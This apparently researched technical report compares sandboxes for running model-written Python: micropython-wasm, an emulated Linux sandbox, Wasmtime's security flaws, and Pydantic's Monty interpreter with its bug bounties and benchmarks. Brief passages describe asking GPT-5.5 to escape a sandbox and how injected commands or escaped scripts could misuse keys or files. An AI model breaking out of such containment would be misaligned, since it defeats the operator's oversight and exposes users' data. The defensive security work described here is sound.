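The package also offers a simpler method that starts a new interpreter for each piece of code and reruns all the earlier successful pieces before running the new one. Pydantic used this approach to test CPython under Wasmtime. Rerunning the earlier code recreates the variables but also repeats any effects outside the sandbox. If an agent's first step calls a host function that sends an email, the second step sends the email again. A step that uses the current time or a random number may give a different result when rerun.

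### How far to trust micropython-wasm

Willison calls the project a "vibe-coded sandbox" because coding agents wrote most of it, and he does not recommend it to anyone unwilling to take a significant risk. Its module was built from a proposed, still-experimental change to MicroPython, and one of the usual final processing steps failed during the build. According to its PyPI page, the package needs stress tests before anyone relies on it for hostile or long-running code.

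Willison also asked GPT-5.5 to break out of the sandbox, and it had not succeeded by the time of the announcement. This is weak evidence of security, since a skilled attacker or a newer model might still succeed. The stronger argument is that the project adds only 78 lines of C and leaves isolation to Wasmtime. According to Willison, a serious mistake in those lines could at worst make the WebAssembly program fail, which is true if Wasmtime works correctly and the script has no useful host functions.

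Willison hopes that companies with professional security teams will adopt the approach and publish their own versions. For now, micropython-wasm seems best suited to small calculations on a user's own data, where a sandbox escape would expose only that user.

### A whole Linux system in WebAssembly

Another way to supply missing software is to put an entire operating system in the sandbox. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) announced a prototype in November that runs Alpine Linux, a small version of Linux, in an emulator called v86. The emulator imitates a PC's processor, and its WebAssembly code runs in Node.js. A coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex runs outside the sandbox and sends its commands to the emulated machine.

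Python in this sandbox is an ordinary Linux program, so it can use threads, subprocesses and ctypes. A call through ctypes reaches a Linux library inside the emulator, not JavaScript. Native packages don't need a WebAssembly build, but the emulated processor is 32-bit, and some projects publish only 64-bit Linux wheels. Programs also run more slowly under emulation than they would directly.

The sandbox can access only the folders that the user chooses, and it has no network connection by default. The user can allow particular websites through a proxy, a program that forwards requests. The proxy can add an API key to a request after it leaves the sandbox, so the agent never receives the key. An injected command could still make the service do anything the key permits. It could also damage the project's files, because the sample command gives the sandbox write access to the project folder.

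Node.js still has the user's normal permissions, so a flaw in the emulator could expose the whole account. The announcement includes two other prototypes with the same interface, one based on Apple's containers and one on a virtual machine, so an operator can change the sandbox without changing the agent.

### What each host function gives back

An application can add its own host functions to the short list of WASI functions. For example, a sandbox that can add up readings may be of little use if it can't look up a customer's tariff, so the application adds a function for that. As in Pyodide, the function runs with the application's permissions and has to check its arguments. If it accepts any database query instead of just a customer number, neither WASI nor Wasmtime checks what the query contains.

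boomslang and micropython-wasm pass values to host functions as text, usually in JSON. The script receives a copy of the result, not a proxy for the host's object, so it can't follow references from that object to others, as it might in Pyodide. But micropython-wasm also passes the error message from a failed host function back to the script, so a database error that included a password would expose it.

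If scripts need web access, the package's PyPI page recommends a host function that fetches pages only from approved sites, with limits on time, redirects and response size. It warns against giving scripts raw network connections. Host functions use memory that Wasmtime's limit doesn't count. The package limits each returned result to 256 KiB by default, but the function may use far more memory while preparing it.

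### Wasmtime's security record

All these restrictions depend on Wasmtime enforcing them correctly. Its developers write it in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and test it continuously with automatically generated inputs. They have also used mathematical proofs to check part of its main compiler. Even so, Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) announced 12 flaws, three times as many as in all of 2025. The team had found 11 of them in three weeks with the help of language models.

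The table also includes later advisories from INCIBE's *CVE-2026-58494* (2026), vuln.today's *Wasmtime* and the Rust security database RustSec. It is not a complete list, and the scores come from different versions of the rating system.

| Date in 2026 | Advisories | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 April | CVE-2026-34971 and CVE-2026-34987 | Critical, 9.0 each |
| 9 April | Ten others | Seven moderate, three low |
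| 8 July | CVE-2026-58494 | Medium, 6.5 |
| 23 October | CVE-2026-115889 and CVE-2026-115893 | Critical, 9.9 each |
| 19 November | RUSTSEC-2026-0566 to RUSTSEC-2026-0573 | One medium, two low, five with no rating shown |
| 20 November | RUSTSEC-2026-0587 | High |

The new tools made existing flaws easier to find, so the increase does not show that Wasmtime became less safe in 2026. In April the team found nothing new after the second week of its search, but the October advisories show that serious flaws remained. The proofs also had a gap because the team had not updated them to match recent changes in the compiler.

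The scores may be too high for a Python sandbox. An attacker can exploit some compiler flaws only with a hostile WebAssembly module, but here the operator supplies the module and the attacker controls only the Python script. This arrangement protects less against flaws in the WASI functions, because any script that opens a file uses them. RustSec lists the high-severity flaw of 20 November under the package that provides those functions.

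An operator has to install Wasmtime's security updates quickly, including when the engine is part of another package. The project sometimes gives advance warning. For example, *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-05-21* (Crichton, 2026) gave one day's notice of a release that fixed a high-severity flaw.

In the simplest arrangement, Wasmtime runs inside the application's process, so a script that escaped the sandbox could reach the application's passwords and other users' data. Running scripts in a separate process without credentials is safer, as it was for n8n. For high-risk services, the micropython-wasm documentation also recommends putting each process in a container and setting operating-system limits on memory and processor time.

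## Monty: a small interpreter built for model-written code

Pyodide and CPython's WASI build run the standard Python interpreter inside WebAssembly. Pydantic found no safe and fast way to run Pyodide on a server, so it wrote a new interpreter, Monty, that supports only part of the language. Monty is written in Rust and normally runs as ordinary machine code, without WebAssembly. Pydantic (2026) released version 1.7.0 on 24 November and labels it ready for production. In April the company still called Monty experimental.

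Other companies use Monty to let models combine tool calls in Python. According to Pydantic, Monty is the default interpreter for this feature in FastMCP, Prefect's framework for building MCP servers, and Hugging Face uses it to run model-written code in its own MCP server.

### Access only through the host

Like CPython, Monty translates a script into bytecode and executes it. But its bytecode has no operation for opening a file, connecting to a network, reading an environment variable or starting a program. A script can't reach ctypes or a JavaScript bridge, whichever objects it inspects, because Pydantic never built either into Monty. The `open` function only sends a request to the host.

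The two exceptions are the clock, which a script can read by default, and the random seed, which the operating system supplies by default. Pydantic calls the clock a weak capability because a script can use it to measure elapsed time. The application can freeze the clock and fix the seed, which also makes runs repeatable.

The application can give a script functions, selected objects or a folder. Monty opens a shared folder once and looks up every path from there, so neither `..` nor a symbolic link can lead outside it. The folder can be read-only or writable. There is also an overlay mode, in which the script can change files, but Monty keeps the changes in memory and discards them when the code finishes.

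Monty can limit memory and execution time, but these limits are off until the application sets them. The execution clock stops while a script waits for a host function, so the application should also limit the number of host calls and how long each one takes. In *pydantic-monty investigation*, Willison (2026) had the coding agent Claude Code examine the limits, and they appeared to work as advertised.

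### Pausing a script until someone approves

Suppose a shop's support assistant can call two functions, `get_order` and `issue_refund`. A customer reports that three glasses in order A-1042 arrived broken, and the model writes:

```python
order = get_order("A-1042")
amount = order["unit_price"] * 3
reference = issue_refund("A-1042", amount)
f"Refunded {amount:.2f}, reference {reference}"
```

The shop wants a person to approve every refund, so the application runs the script one call at a time:

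```python
from pydantic_monty import Monty

with Monty() as pool, pool.checkout() as session:
    call = session.feed_start(script)       # pauses at get_order
    call = call.resume({"return_value": get_order(*call.args)})
    print(call.function_name, call.args)    # issue_refund ('A-1042', 36.0)
    saved = call.dump()
```

At the first call, Monty pauses and gives the application the function's name and arguments. The application looks up the order and returns a unit price of 12.0. The script multiplies the price by three and pauses again at `issue_refund`. The dump method then turns the whole interpreter, including its variables and the unfinished call, into a few kilobytes of data. The application can store the data in a database and shut Monty down.

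When a manager approves the refund the next morning, the application continues, possibly on another machine:

```python
with Monty() as pool, pool.checkout() as session:
    call = session.load_snapshot(saved)
    reference = issue_refund(*call.args)
    done = call.resume({"return_value": reference})
    print(done.output)                      # Refunded 36.00, reference R-77
```

The script resumes in the middle of its third line, without looking up the order again. A real application would also check the function's name before answering each call, because the model may call the functions in a different order.

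Pydantic's *Snapshots* explains that this works because a paused script holds no open files, network connections or threads. Everything it needs is in the interpreter's memory. By contrast, micropython-wasm has to keep its interpreter running while it waits. According to Pydantic, neither Pyodide nor CPython under Wasmtime can save a paused script. Some virtual machines can, but they save their entire memory, which takes hundreds of megabytes.

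Monty does not check who produced the saved data, so someone who could alter the database might change the refund from 36 to 3,600. The application should sign the data or keep it in storage that only trusted code can change. It also has to record that it has used an approval, because nothing stops it from loading the same snapshot twice and paying twice. Some new versions of Monty cannot read older snapshots, in which case the application has to rerun the earlier code, including its side effects.

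### What the language leaves out

Monty's supported subset of Python grew considerably during 2026. When Willison tried Monty in February (*Running Pydantic’s Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly*, 2026), it did not support class definitions, `with` statements or `match` statements. Pydantic has since added all three. The table shows the main features and gaps that Pydantic's *Limitations* and *Classes* describe.

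| Area | What works | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Packages | Modules that the application supplies | Installed packages, including NumPy and pandas |
| Standard library | About 30 modules, most of them only in part, such as json, re, csv, datetime and statistics | Most of the library, including enum, io, string, logging and urllib |
| Classes | Methods, simple dataclasses, and inheritance from other classes in the script | `super()`, properties, class methods, metaclasses, and subclasses of built-in types |
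| Statements | Functions, loops, comprehensions, `try`, `with`, `match` and `await` | `del`, `async for` and `async with` |

Pydantic leaves out some modules, such as socket, subprocess and ctypes, for security, and has not written others yet. The documentation is inconsistent about generator functions, which produce values one at a time. *Limitations* lists them as unsupported, but *Snapshots* describes how a paused generator keeps its place, so Pydantic has probably added support for them recently.

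### Learning the subset from error messages

Models will sometimes use a feature that Monty lacks. Pydantic is betting that they can recover by reading the error message. For example, if a model defines its own exception with `class OutOfStock(Exception)`, Monty raises an error with the message that classes can inherit only from `object` and from classes defined in Python. The model can then rewrite the script to use the built-in `ValueError`. Willison considered Monty's small subset of Python no real problem because models are very good at correcting code in response to errors.

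Monty rejects unsupported syntax, such as `del`, before it runs any of the script, but it raises the error for the custom exception only when it reaches the class definition. Curiosity's *The language subset*, the documentation for a port of Monty, points out that a script that fails halfway may already have had side effects. If the script has already issued a refund, for example, the corrected version could issue another. Monty's optional type checker can catch some such errors in advance, including calls to missing library functions.

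Some differences produce no error. In ordinary Python, a class can define a `__bool__` method so that an empty basket counts as false. Monty ignores this method and treats every such object as true, so the code under `if basket:` would run even when the basket is empty. The result is plausible but wrong, with no error message showing the model what went wrong. Pydantic documents these differences, so an application can warn the model about them.

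Pydantic's *Agent Sandboxes*, the page for its hosted version of Monty, reports an October 2026 benchmark with 5,276 runs, five applications and eight models. On long tasks, seven of the eight models succeeded more often when they wrote Python for Monty than when they called tools separately. The eighth completed every task both ways. Claude Haiku 5.5's success rate rose from 64% to 94%, and it used 70% fewer tokens. These results show that models can do useful work within Monty's subset of Python, but the benchmark did not compare Monty with full Python, so it does not measure how much the missing features affect performance.

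The main objection to Monty is that an incomplete Python will always trail the real one. Several earlier alternatives fell behind, including Jython, which stopped at Python 2.7, and IronPython, which reached 3.4. Monty follows Python 3.14, so it is already one version behind. Samuel Colvin, the founder of Pydantic, answered the objection on the podcast *Talk Python* in March by arguing that earlier interpreters failed because developers would not move an application to one unless it behaved almost exactly like CPython. Monty doesn't require anyone to move an application, because it runs short Python scripts that a model writes and can rewrite.

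Monty works well for scripts that mostly call tools, filter the results and do arithmetic, but it is much weaker for data analysis. Pigment's prototype relied on pandas, which a model can't use in Monty even with helpful error messages. Colvin's solution is for the application to offer functions that do the work outside Monty, such as one that runs a DuckDB query. Pydantic recommends a container or virtual machine for agents that install packages or run build tools.

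Colvin also said in the interview that models rarely needed classes, but Pydantic later added them. Monty's subset of Python may keep growing as models use more of the language, and each addition is more code to secure.

### Three public bounties

Pydantic has offered money to anyone who can break out of Monty. Colvin (2026) announced the first bounty in *Hack Monty* on 20 April, offering $5,000 for reading a secret from a public server that had no other sandbox. According to Pydantic, the server received almost 1.5 million requests from about 650 internet addresses, which led to 65 submissions. Owen Kwan of Veria Labs found the secret within 48 hours through a memory-safety flaw that let a script run machine code on the server. Pydantic paid the bounty and fixed the flaw in version 0.0.16.

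Rust developers can mark small parts of a program as "unsafe" and take responsibility for memory safety there themselves. The flaw involved one of these parts. Pydantic rechecked the others and said it was confident that no memory-safety problems remained.

Pydantic also paid $300 to Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE for a weakness in the challenge's virtual file system. Meanwhile, some participants had read a fake secret that another participant had written to the expected file. In an update to the announcement, Pydantic blamed a confusing interface that Colvin had written and then misused. Monty could not have prevented this, because the mistake was in the host's code.

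Pydantic, Prefect and Hugging Face offered $10,000 for the second bounty, which Colvin (2026) announced in *Hack Monty 2* on 30 May. According to Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results*, nobody escaped the interpreter or read either of the two secrets, and Pydantic paid nothing. Participants reported crashes and problems with resource limits.

The third round ran in August with a prize of up to $20,000. Its rules also covered escapes from a shared folder and crashes of the server that managed the sandboxes. *Agent Sandboxes* mentions the round but gives no result. Pydantic had planned to release version 1.0 afterwards and did so in the autumn, so any problems the round revealed were probably fixable. A continuing bounty now covers new reports.

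The first round is the most informative because it showed that a skilled attacker could escape an early version in two days. The second is encouraging but proves less, since the people most able to find a flaw may not have taken part. None of the three rounds could have tested the features Monty has gained since August.

### Monty compared with Pyodide

A script in Pyodide can reach the JavaScript runtime through features that work as intended. To escape Monty, a script has to exploit a bug in the interpreter or misuse something the application supplied. Monty also has much less code than CPython for an attacker to search, and the developer can list everything a script may use. These are clear advantages for an application that only needs to combine a few tools.

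The disadvantage is that a script exploiting a bug to corrupt Monty can gain control of an ordinary process on the application's machine, whereas WebAssembly still confines a script that corrupts CPython inside Pyodide. Prefect acknowledged this risk when it helped fund the second bounty, describing an escape from an embedded sandbox as "a host compromise".

Pydantic has since reduced the damage by moving the interpreter from the application into a separate worker process. Pydantic's *Worker execution* explains that a crash now stops only the worker. The worker also starts with no environment variables, so the kind of secret that Kwan read would no longer be there. But it still runs under the application's account, so an escaped script could read any file that account can. By default, each worker also serves up to 1,000 sessions before Pydantic's software replaces it, so a compromised worker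 could see other users' data. Developers should set this limit to one if their application's users do not trust one another.

### Adding WebAssembly as a second layer

Monty can itself run inside WebAssembly. Pydantic's *Getting Started with JavaScript* describes an official build that runs in a web worker in browsers and in a worker thread under Node.js. In that build, a flaw like the one from the first bounty would give an attacker control of the module's linear memory but not of the machine, as long as the WebAssembly engine worked correctly. The separation is weaker in one respect. A worker thread shares a process with its host, so the application can fail too if that process runs out of memory or the JavaScript engine crashes.

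In February, Willison compiled Monty to WebAssembly both as a separate module and as a package that runs inside Pyodide. The separate module is safer, because a script that escaped from Monty inside Pyodide could reach Pyodide's bridge to JavaScript. Fugue Labs' *monty-go* avoids JavaScript by running Monty in wazero, a WebAssembly engine for Go programs.

A container or a separate machine can also provide the second layer. Pydantic sells a server version of Monty that runs in its own container. On standard plans, Pydantic's hosted service limits each run to 50 milliseconds of processor time and each session to 20 MiB of memory.

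## Start-up time, running speed and memory

Pydantic gave latency as one reason for retiring its Pyodide server, and Monty starts much faster than Pyodide. The interpreter also has to be downloaded, scripts may run more slowly than in ordinary Python, and each open sandbox uses memory. Start-up time matters most in an application that opens a new sandbox for every question, while running speed and memory matter more in a data-analysis session that lasts all afternoon.

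### Download size

On the first visit, a page that uses Pyodide downloads 6.4 MB and then takes 4 to 5 seconds to initialise it, according to Pyodide's *Roadmap*. *Pluot* (2026), a paper on visualisation software, gives the same size and notes that each imported package adds to it. The usual scientific packages bring the total to tens of megabytes, according to *4Cast Lab* (2026), which describes a forecasting application. At 10 megabits per second, 6.4 MB takes about 5 seconds to download and 30 MB takes 24. The browser caches the files, so later visits are faster. 4Cast Lab's developers wrote its calculations in JavaScript partly to avoid this download, and use Python only to check the results.

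On a server, the operator can download everything before the first user arrives. The CPython build for WASI is a 13 MB download, and Pyodide is about 12 MB plus 50 MB for Deno. Containers need larger downloads. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) started a container with pandas, PyTorch and the language library NLTK on a machine that did not yet have the container's files. The start took 17.4 seconds, including 15 seconds to download and unpack the packages, even over a fast connection.

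### Pydantic's start-up measurements

In September 2026, Pydantic compared several sandboxes from an Apple M3 Max computer in London. It measured the time from requesting a new sandbox to receiving the result of 1 + 1. It then ran ten short commands in a sandbox that was already open, as an agent working in steps might. The commands created a list of orders, defined a function and printed a report.

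| Sandbox | New sandbox | Ten commands in an open sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Monty, from a running pool | 0.8 ms | 0.4 ms |
| CPython under Wasmtime, compiled in advance | 16 ms | 180 ms |
| Docker container | 195 ms | 700 ms |
| Daytona, a hosted sandbox service | 1,500 ms | 400 ms |
| Pyodide under Deno | 2,700 ms | 35 ms |

Pydantic has an interest in the result because it makes Monty and sells a server version, but it names the script it used and describes each set-up in detail. Most of the start-up figures come from a single attempt. Monty was also the only system with a pool of worker processes that the application starts in advance. This does not change the ranking, because creating a new pool takes only 5 ms.

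The Pyodide figure may be out of date. Pydantic tested version 0.28.2 through mcp-run-python, which it had archived in January, although Pyodide 314.0 had been available since June. The hosted service's result is also uncertain. Daytona advertises sandbox creation in under 90 ms, but Pydantic could not reproduce this. Network delays explained at most about 200 ms of Daytona's 1.5-second result.

Wasmtime's 16 ms start-up depends on compiling the interpreter in advance. Starting from Wasmtime's own cache took about 95 ms, and compiling from scratch took about 340 ms. An ordinary Python process took about 30 ms, and *EffGen* (2026) reports a similar median of 28 ms for a lightly isolated process on a Linux machine. Since CPython can start in 16 ms in WebAssembly, WebAssembly alone does not explain Pyodide's 2.7 seconds, which also include starting Deno and setting up the JavaScript side of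 Pyodide.

### When a slow start pays off

Pyodide was the slowest to start but ran the ten commands faster than anything except Monty. It could therefore catch up in a long session. If each command takes a tenth of the time for ten, the total times in milliseconds for n commands are:

- Pyodide: 2,700 + 3.5n
- Wasmtime: 16 + 18n
- Docker: 195 + 70n

Pyodide and Wasmtime take the same total time when the number of commands is (2,700 − 16) / (18 − 3.5), or about 185. The same calculation for Docker gives about 38 commands. Few agents run that many in one session. DSPy's recursive language models, for example, stop after 20 rounds by default.

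These break-even points are rough because the time per command was not constant. Only Monty kept its variables between commands in this test. The other sandboxes reran all the earlier commands before each new one, so ten commands required 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 executions, and 185 would require 17,205. With very short commands, starting Python each time may still take longer than the rerunning, but with longer commands the rerunning soon takes more time.

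An ordinary Pyodide interpreter keeps its variables, so it doesn't need to rerun earlier commands. The retired server discarded them after each call. Suppose every command takes one second in both systems, Pyodide keeps its variables and Wasmtime reruns the earlier commands. Pyodide is then ahead after three commands instead of 185, having taken 2.7 + 3 = 5.7 seconds, while Wasmtime has taken just over 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 seconds.

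Docker can also keep variables between calls. In *Executing as You Generate*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) left one Python process running inside a container and sent it each new piece of code, which added about 1 ms per call. Pyodide would probably never match the speed of a container set up this way.

### How fast Python runs

According to Pyodide's *Roadmap*, Python code runs 3 to 5 times slower in Pyodide than in native Python (CPython compiled for the machine's own processor). Bachmann and colleagues measured a smaller gap on a calculation that repeats one formula two million times. A small benchmark table, *Script execution time measurements (seconds)*, compares CPython 3.11 with Pyodide 0.24.1 on a script with and without NumPy. In *Improving performance with WebAssembly*, the contributor rth found a much wider gap for large matrix multiplications.

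| Work | Native Python | Pyodide | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python loop (Bachmann and colleagues) | 0.14 s | 0.38 s | 2.7 times |
| Script in pure Python (*Script execution time measurements (seconds)*) | 0.151 s | 0.583 s | 3.9 times |
| The same task with NumPy (*Script execution time measurements (seconds)*) | 0.255 s | 0.968 s | 3.8 times |
| Matrix multiplication (rth) | Not given | Not given | About 10 times |

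The NumPy row is weak evidence of performance on large arrays. Native Python took longer with NumPy than without it, which suggests that the script made many small calls instead of a few big ones. The matrix test is a better guide to heavy numerical work.

All these tests used versions of Pyodide older than 314. The *Roadmap* figure is at least two years old, although *Pluot* still cited it in 2026. Chatham told the 2025 language summit that performance was "not great compared to native Python", according to the Python Software Foundation. EuroPython's *Hood Chatham* page includes a description of a 2026 talk that still mentions a "large gap" in interpreter speed, but also recent progress in closing it. Anyone choosing Pyodide today would benefit from timing a few typical scripts in the current version.

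Part of the gap comes from WebAssembly itself. Jangda and Powers (2019), in *Not So Fast*, found that programs compiled to WebAssembly ran on average 45% slower than native code in Firefox and 55% slower in Chrome. Some causes were missing browser optimisations, while others were inherent in WebAssembly. For example, when a program calls a function through a pointer, the engine first checks the function's type. CPython makes such calls constantly, because each type of object has its own functions for operations such as adding and comparing.

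WebAssembly's restrictions on jumps also slow an interpreter. CPython runs a script by reading bytecode instructions one at a time and jumping to the C code that carries out each one. A native interpreter can jump straight from the code for one instruction to the code for the next. WebAssembly does not allow jumps to arbitrary places, so an interpreter compiled to it may have to return to a central switch statement after each instruction.

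In an alternative design, known as tail calling, the code for each instruction ends by calling the code for the next. wingolog's *the value of a performance oracle* (2026) reports a test of both designs in a small interpreter called Raven. In native code, the switch version was 1.5 times slower than the tail-calling one. The tail-calling version was slower than the switch version under Wasmtime but faster under Wastrel, another WebAssembly system. Better engines could therefore recover some of the lost speed.

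NumPy processes large arrays mostly in compiled loops, so interpreter speed matters less. The gap comes mainly from hardware features that the compiled WebAssembly code cannot use. Native numerical libraries use SIMD instructions, which process several numbers at once, and spread large calculations over several processor cores. rth's WebAssembly build had no SIMD. *WgPy* (2025) notes that NumPy in Pyodide can use only one processor thread. rth's test also limited the native library to one thread, so the difference could be more than tenfold on an ordinary laptop with many cores. Contributors to OpenBLAS, the native library in that test, have since proposed SIMD routines for WebAssembly, according to CodSpeed's *Add WebAssembly SIMD STRSM and DTRSM kernels*.

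These differences are tolerable for most model-written scripts. At the three- to fivefold slowdown given in the *Roadmap*, a script that takes 0.1 seconds in native Python takes 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, which a user will hardly notice. A ten-minute simulation would take 30 to 50 minutes, so it is better run in a container.

The choice of engine also affects speed. *Performance of WebAssembly runtimes in 2026* (2026) tested a cryptography library written in C, which ran 2.41 times slower than native code under Wasmtime and 7.95 times slower under Node.js. Python scripts will not show the same ratios, because cryptography relies on arithmetic with very large numbers, for which standard WebAssembly has no direct instructions. With newer instructions for that arithmetic, the library ran 1.46 times slower than native code under Wasmtime.

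*Bringing Managed Language Support to WebAssembly with External Library Linking* (2026) reports far worse results for Python inside the engine WasmEdge, which was on average 689 times slower than native Python on one library and 449 times slower on another. The paper attributes this to running an interpreter inside WebAssembly, but Pyodide does the same and its measured slowdown is much smaller. WasmEdge may have been interpreting the WebAssembly instructions instead of compiling them to machine code. The cryptography benchmark was first run that way by mistake, and WasmEdge looked extremely slow until the benchmark's author changed a command-line option.

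### Warm pools

An application can hide a slow start by starting interpreters before it needs them. In a browser, the page can load Pyodide while the user types the first question. On a server, the operator can keep a pool of unused interpreters, give one to each new session and start a replacement immediately.

The size of the pool depends on demand. If two sessions begin every second and an interpreter takes 2.7 seconds to start, an average of 5.4 sessions begin while one replacement is loading. The operator therefore needs at least six spares, and more to cover busy moments. Every spare uses memory while it waits, but an idle Monty worker takes only about 2 MB, so even a large pool of them uses little memory.

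Returning a used interpreter to the pool would save another start, but it carries the usual risks of sharing an interpreter between users.

### Memory snapshots

Another remedy is to start each sandbox from a saved copy of an interpreter's memory, as HubSpot's boomslang does. Cloudflare does this with Pyodide in Python Workers, a service that runs customers' programs on its servers. According to Cloudflare's *How Python Workers Work*, when a customer uploads a program, Cloudflare starts Pyodide, runs the program's top-level code, including its imports, and then saves the linear memory. When a request arrives and no copy of the program is running, Cloudflare loads the saved memory into a new instance, which can answer without repeating the imports.

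Linear memory is easy to copy, but it does not hold the whole state of Pyodide. Cloudflare's *Python Workers redux* explains what else has to match:

- Compiled packages such as NumPy add entries to a table of functions outside linear memory. Cloudflare records the order in which the packages loaded and reloads them in the same order and positions.
- Python's references to JavaScript objects are in another table. Cloudflare records how to find each object from the global scope and looks it up again. If it can't find an object this way, it rejects the upload.
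- A saved random-number generator would produce the same "random" numbers in every copy. Cloudflare blocks its use before the snapshot and gives it a new seed afterwards.

Python also chooses a random seed at startup for the hash tables it uses to implement dictionaries, and the seed cannot be changed afterward. All copies made from one snapshot therefore share the same seed, a drawback that Cloudflare accepts.

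Cloudflare's *Python cold start improvements* (2025) reports that a program importing three common web packages starts in an average of 1.027 seconds with a snapshot, compared with about 10 seconds without one. The same test took 2.502 seconds on Amazon's Lambda service and 3.069 seconds on Google Cloud Run. The Lambda test did not use SnapStart, Amazon's own snapshot feature, for which Amazon charges extra to store and restore snapshots. The results therefore don't show that Pyodide starts faster than native Python when both use snapshots.

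Cloudflare also reuses running instances for new requests when it can. This suits Python Workers, because the same customer's program handles all the requests. A service for model-written code would instead load a clean copy for each session and then pass in the script. It could include pandas in the snapshot but should take the snapshot before loading any private data.

Cloudflare's snapshots contain an idle interpreter. A script paused in the middle of a function call has additional state that Cloudflare does not try to save, so the snapshots are consistent with Pydantic's statement that Pyodide cannot save a paused script.

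Adding every useful package to one snapshot can cancel out the time it saves, because larger snapshots take longer to restore. Sivaraman and colleagues found in tests with containers that restoring a snapshot took about 0.32 seconds plus 0.0031 seconds for each megabyte. At that rate, a 100 MB snapshot would take 0.63 seconds and a 1,000 MB snapshot 3.4 seconds. Restoring a package from a snapshot took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds, compared with 1.00 to 2.80 seconds for an ordinary import with precompiled bytecode.

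Across 6,833 recorded agent sessions, 31% imported new packages after the first step, so saving only the packages that an agent's first script uses is not enough. Readie instead keeps several small snapshots, predicts which will start each script fastest, and loads any missing packages from disk. It started scripts 3 to 22 times faster than existing methods with the same storage. The figures would differ for Pyodide, but the same trade-off between a snapshot's size and its usefulness probably applies.

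### The memory ceiling

Pyodide's packages are labelled `wasm32` because their code uses 32-bit addresses, which limit linear memory to 2^32 bytes, or 4 GiB. WebAssembly now also supports 64-bit addresses, but using them would require rebuilding Pyodide's interpreter and every native package.

Data analysis can reach the limit sooner than the size of a file suggests. A pandas table with 10 million rows and 20 columns of ordinary decimal numbers takes 10,000,000 × 20 × 8 bytes, or 1.6 GB. Sorting it may create a second copy, bringing the total to 3.2 GB. One more copy would exceed the limit, and Python would normally raise a MemoryError. The model can then read only the columns it needs or process the file in parts.

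WebAssembly's linear memory can grow but not shrink. When a script deletes a large table, Python can reuse the space, but other programs on the machine cannot. An operator who keeps interpreters open for long sessions may need to replace those that have grown too large.

The 4 GiB limit on linear memory does not prevent scripts from exhausting a server's memory. Four scripts that each fill their linear memory can use up a 16 GB machine, and a script can also use the bridge to create large JavaScript objects outside linear memory. Deno's permission flags do not limit memory. The heap size setting in V8, Deno's JavaScript engine, covers JavaScript objects but not linear memory, so the cap on a Deno process has to be set outside Deno. If the process exceeds that cap, the operating system kills it and the session's variables are lost.

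### Stopping a script

To stop a script, a page writes a request to a small area of memory that it shares with Pyodide's web worker. The page cannot write to the interpreter's own memory, which is private to the worker, as Chatham explained in *Interrupt handling for wasm32-emscripten builds without pthreads* (2022).

According to Pyodide's *Interrupting execution*, the interrupt request is the number 2, the code for the signal that Ctrl-C sends. When Python detects the request, it resets the number to 0 and raises a KeyboardInterrupt. The page should also write 0 before each new script, because a click on Stop just after one script finishes could otherwise interrupt the next.

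Compiled code responds to an interrupt only if its developers made it check for signals. 4Cast Lab's developers say they also chose JavaScript because a long Python call is hard to stop. Their program returns control to the page after each round of training and testing, so the user can follow its progress and stop it. An application can do something similar in Python by telling the model to split a long job into several scripts.

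Killing the interpreter always stops a running script. *Interrupting Execution*, the documentation for a browser-based Python tool, describes ending the worker, starting a new one and setting a time limit for all scripts. Under Deno, the application can kill the process. The timer has to run outside the Python thread, because an endless loop would keep a timer in that thread from firing.

Killing the interpreter ends the session, so it makes sense to request an ordinary interrupt first and kill the interpreter only if the script is still running a second or two later. A spare interpreter from a pool shortens the wait for the next script.

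### Compared with the time a model takes

The user also waits for the model to write the script. Sun and colleagues measured this wait for seven models on several sets of data-analysis and programming tasks, running the code in Docker. The table shows four of the models on one set of questions about data files and includes only scripts that ran without errors. The last column adds Pydantic's figure for Pyodide and assumes the application starts Pyodide when it sends the question to the model.

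| Model | Writing the script | Running it in Docker | Remaining wait for Pyodide to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.9 s | 0.6 s | None |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.4 s | 0.6 s | None |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 1.1 s | 0.6 s | 1.6 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.7 s | 0.6 s | 2.0 s |

The application can hide all of Pyodide's start-up time without a pool or a snapshot if the model is slow, but with a fast model the user would wait longer for Pyodide than for the model. The difference between Monty's 0.8 ms start-up and Wasmtime's 16 ms is too small for a user to notice, although it could affect the cost of a service that starts thousands of sandboxes a minute.

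Running speed can matter as much as start-up. If Pyodide took 3 to 5 times as long to run these scripts, 0.6 seconds of running time would become 1.8 to 3 seconds, and starting Pyodide early would not hide that delay.

Sun and colleagues' system, EAGER, also hides part of the running time by running each complete statement while the model is still writing the next one. This reduced the total wait by up to 37% for scripts without errors. They did not test it with Pyodide, but Pyodide can also keep variables between pieces of code. Because a statement may have effects that the application cannot undo, EAGER waits for the whole script if it finds certain standard modules, such as those for changing files or using the network. It would not recognise an application's own function for issuing refunds unless the developer added it to EAGER's list of things to check for.
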